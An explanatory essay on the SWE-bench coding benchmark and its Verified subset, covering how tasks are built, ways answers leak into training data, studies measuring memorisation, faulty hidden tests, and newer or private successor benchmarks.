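Bug reports on GitHub are another large source of test problems. When a project fixes a reported bug, its public record contains the report, the fix and often a test that checks the fix. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 such records into a test of whether a model can repair existing software.

### One task

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a small task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user reported that Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The project's fix changed two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

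The model receives the issue report and all of Django's code as it stood before the repair, and has to change it. Hidden tests then check the result. At least one fails on the old code and passes after the real repair, and others check that existing features still work.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

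A SWE-bench task's record includes the project, the date and the pull request number, but has no field for the people who wrote the issue or the fix. Readers can find their names by looking up the pull request on GitHub.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to screen out tasks with unclear reports or unfair tests. Verified became a standard way to compare coding models.

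### Three kinds of leak

A model can get the answer to the username task in three ways without working it out:

| Where the answer is | Example | Do issues from after the training cutoff prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The report that the model receives | the user suggests `\Z` | no |
| The thread, repair or discussion in the training corpus | the pull request that made the change | yes, unless the same fix was already public |
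| The project's later code in the training corpus | any newer release of Django | yes |

A corpus builder could remove every issue and pull request and still have the third leak, because the repaired file is ordinary source code. StarCoder 2's corpus contained issues, pull requests and repository code, so it could have had the last two leaks.

Even when an issue is newer than the training cutoff, a model may have learned the project's older code very well. This makes its score on Django a poor guide to how it would perform on a company's private code. It doesn't count as a leaked answer, though, since experienced programmers also know their projects' code.

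Models can also find the answer during the test if their copy of the project includes its later history. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it prevents this by deleting all history after the original issue and blocking network access.

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) gives direct evidence that SWE-bench leaked into training data. It used software to search StarCoder's pretraining data, then checked the matches by hand. It found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full test there, according to Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* These figures are minimums, because the software could miss copies.

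In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked whether memorisation affected scores. They told the models which files to change and compared results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers concluded that models were unlikely to be reproducing later versions of the projects, but at such low success rates the comparison could easily have missed some memorisation.

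### Solutions in the report

SWE-Bench+, a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, examined the successful fixes made by an agent based on GPT-4. For about a third of them, the issue report or the comments under it already gave the solution.

Counting solutions found only in comments may exaggerate the problem. In their detailed description of the data, Jimenez and colleagues say they put comments from before the repair in a separate field, which they did not use in their experiments, although their overview describes the comments as part of the problem statement. If the detailed description is right, the models they tested were not given solutions that appeared only in comments.

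Another objection is that real bug reports often suggest a fix, and a good assistant should use it. The model still has to judge whether the suggestion is right and find where to apply it, which is a useful skill but an easier one than diagnosing the bug. Every model gets the same report, so the suggestions probably raise scores overall more than they change the ranking.

*BenchChecker* (2026) describes a task whose issue report recommends `raise ValueError`, which is what the actual fix does. It also examines 25 tasks that models failed and whose fixes they had apparently not seen, and finds no explicit solution in any of those reports. This suggests that such hints help, although 15 of the 25 tasks also required changes in several files, which makes them harder too.

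### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked them to name a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file changed in the real repair. The table gives the ten models' average scores, calculated from the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements.

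| Source of the issues | Number | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, no paths in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the SWE-bench projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper's text gives higher scores for the newer issues than its chart does, without an explanation.)

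Liang and colleagues infer that the models have memorized particular tasks and also have a general advantage on the 12 SWE-bench projects. The chart supports only the first inference. With a general advantage, the models should have scored higher on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, but the scores were almost the same.

The gap between old and new issues may have causes other than memorisation. The newer bugs may be harder to locate, or the projects may have moved files since the models were trained. But the gap may also understate the effect of memorisation. Liang and colleagues chose issues that were mostly newer than SWE-bench, but not necessarily newer than each model's training cutoff, so some models may have trained on these too.

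A model could also infer that Django checks usernames in `validators.py` without having been trained on the username report, so naming the right file is weak evidence that the model has memorised the repair.

Liang and colleagues tested models' knowledge of the code more directly by deleting the functions that the real repair changed and asking the models to rewrite them. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token runs in Claude 4 Opus's code matched the original, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. They also gave eight models the lines just before each repaired passage. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some repairs are a single line that a model could predict without having seen it, and this second test has no results on newer issues for comparison.

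Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar file-naming test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7. They compared Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and SWE-rebench, a test that keeps collecting new GitHub issues. These are the results for Claude 3.7 when it saw only the issue text:

| Test | Issues | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 63.2% | 71.0% |
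| BeetleBox | 500 | 12.0% | 44.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 19.3% | 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 8.0% | 30.0% |

The column for every changed file is unfair to the other tests if their repairs involve more files. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of Verified's tasks require changes to only one file, and Prathifkumar and colleagues did not allow for this. Suppose a model finds each of k files with probability q, independently of the others:

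P(all files) = qᵏ

P(at least one file) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 0.6, the model names every file in 60% of one-file repairs but only 22% of three-file repairs. It names at least one file in 60% of one-file repairs and 94% of three-file repairs. Extra files therefore make it easier to score well in the last column, yet Claude 3.7 still did much worse there on the newer issues. That gap of 30 to 40 points is better evidence of memorisation than the larger gap in the other column, although clearer reports in Verified could explain part of it.

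### Disguising the project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept Verified's bugs but made the projects look unfamiliar. They did this in four steps:

1. A language model reworded the issue.
2. Software renamed the project's files, classes and functions. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.
3. Software reordered the definitions in the files that the real repair changed.
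4. A language model rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did.

Unlike MaxxBench, which changes what a task requires, this leaves the bug and the required behaviour alone.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's fall is the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

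For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The models evidently relied much more on familiar names in the code than on the wording of the issue. They could have learned those names from the project's old code, its later code or discussions of the bug, so the experiment cannot show whether they had seen the fix or only had general knowledge of Django.

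New names could also make any project harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked this by disguising 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the new names didn't make the tasks harder, but the test is too small to settle the question. On Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A drop of that size here would be only four or five tasks, which chance variation could mask.

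*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a similar effect on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Replacing the file paths shown to an older model, Qwen2.5-14B, cut its success at picking a faulty file from 62.3% to 42.0%. Good file names help people find bugs too, so memorisation doesn't explain all of this fall.

### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. Its reasons were that faulty tests reject correct repairs, which makes scores too low, and that training on the problems makes scores too high.

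OpenAI looked for faulty tests among 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the report does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the GitHub issue, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name.

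The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 had difficulty solving. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, already more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of Verified has errors. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so faulty tests could explain much of the slowdown.

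But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, another Django task, requires an option named `edit_only`, which the report does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is an example of the third leak, because a model trained on material about Django's later releases can meet a hidden requirement without having been trained on the issue thread.

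To look for memorised tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task in Verified. GPT-5 knew the answers and could adapt its questions, and a second model checked the strongest results in case GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the username task's identifier. It wrote out the complete repair, including the line numbers. Its version of the user's report also contained the corrected pattern, so if it recited the report accurately, this task has the first kind of leak as well.
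- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence from the report, and produced the exact condition that the repair had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The repair had deleted these lines, so they were in the public project beforehand.

Gemini's answer is extremely strong evidence that its training data included the repair. Claude's answer is much weaker evidence, since a model could have learned the quoted lines from an old copy of Astropy.

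OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model recalled. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which experts revealed an issue piece by piece and judged whether the models added details they had not been given. Each model recalled specific parts of the repair or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share was over 65% when weaker signs of recall were counted. Those signs include naming an affected file, which general knowledge of the project might explain.

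None of these figures shows how many points memorisation adds to a score. A model may remember a task but still solve it by ordinary reasoning, and *BenchChecker* describes models that recalled a fix but put it in the wrong place. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", and Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high.

### New issues and private code

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live address the second and third leaks by collecting new issues. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified but only 17.27% of the 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. Most of that gap of almost 30 points could come from harder tasks, as with contest problems from different dates. All four disguising steps together lowered the model's score on Verified by only about 11 points.

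Like LiveCodeBench, these tests need regular updates. Some new issue reports also contain solutions, as earlier ones did, so testers still have to check the text by hand or accept that some tasks will be easier.

OpenAI at first recommended another successor, SWE-bench Pro, which uses code from public and private repositories. OpenAI had searched it for memorised tasks and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after a second audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. It also reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

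Models can pass some of the tasks that the audit classed as broken. One of its two reviews counted 27.4% of the tasks as broken, including 4.1% of all tasks where the main problem was that the tests were too lenient. If the other 23.3% were impossible, no model could score above about 77%. Models must have passed some of them by guessing the hidden requirements or by already knowing them.

Keeping the code private protects better against leaks through public training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, at 38.8%. This is much lower than the leading scores on Verified, but the tasks involve different work, such as billing and tax calculations. Each task also accounts for ten percentage points of the total score.

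Private tasks are also hard for outsiders to audit, and OpenAI's two audits show how many faulty tests can survive expert review. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A company with private tasks could publish most of this without releasing the code, but describing a hidden requirement in detail would reveal part of the answer.
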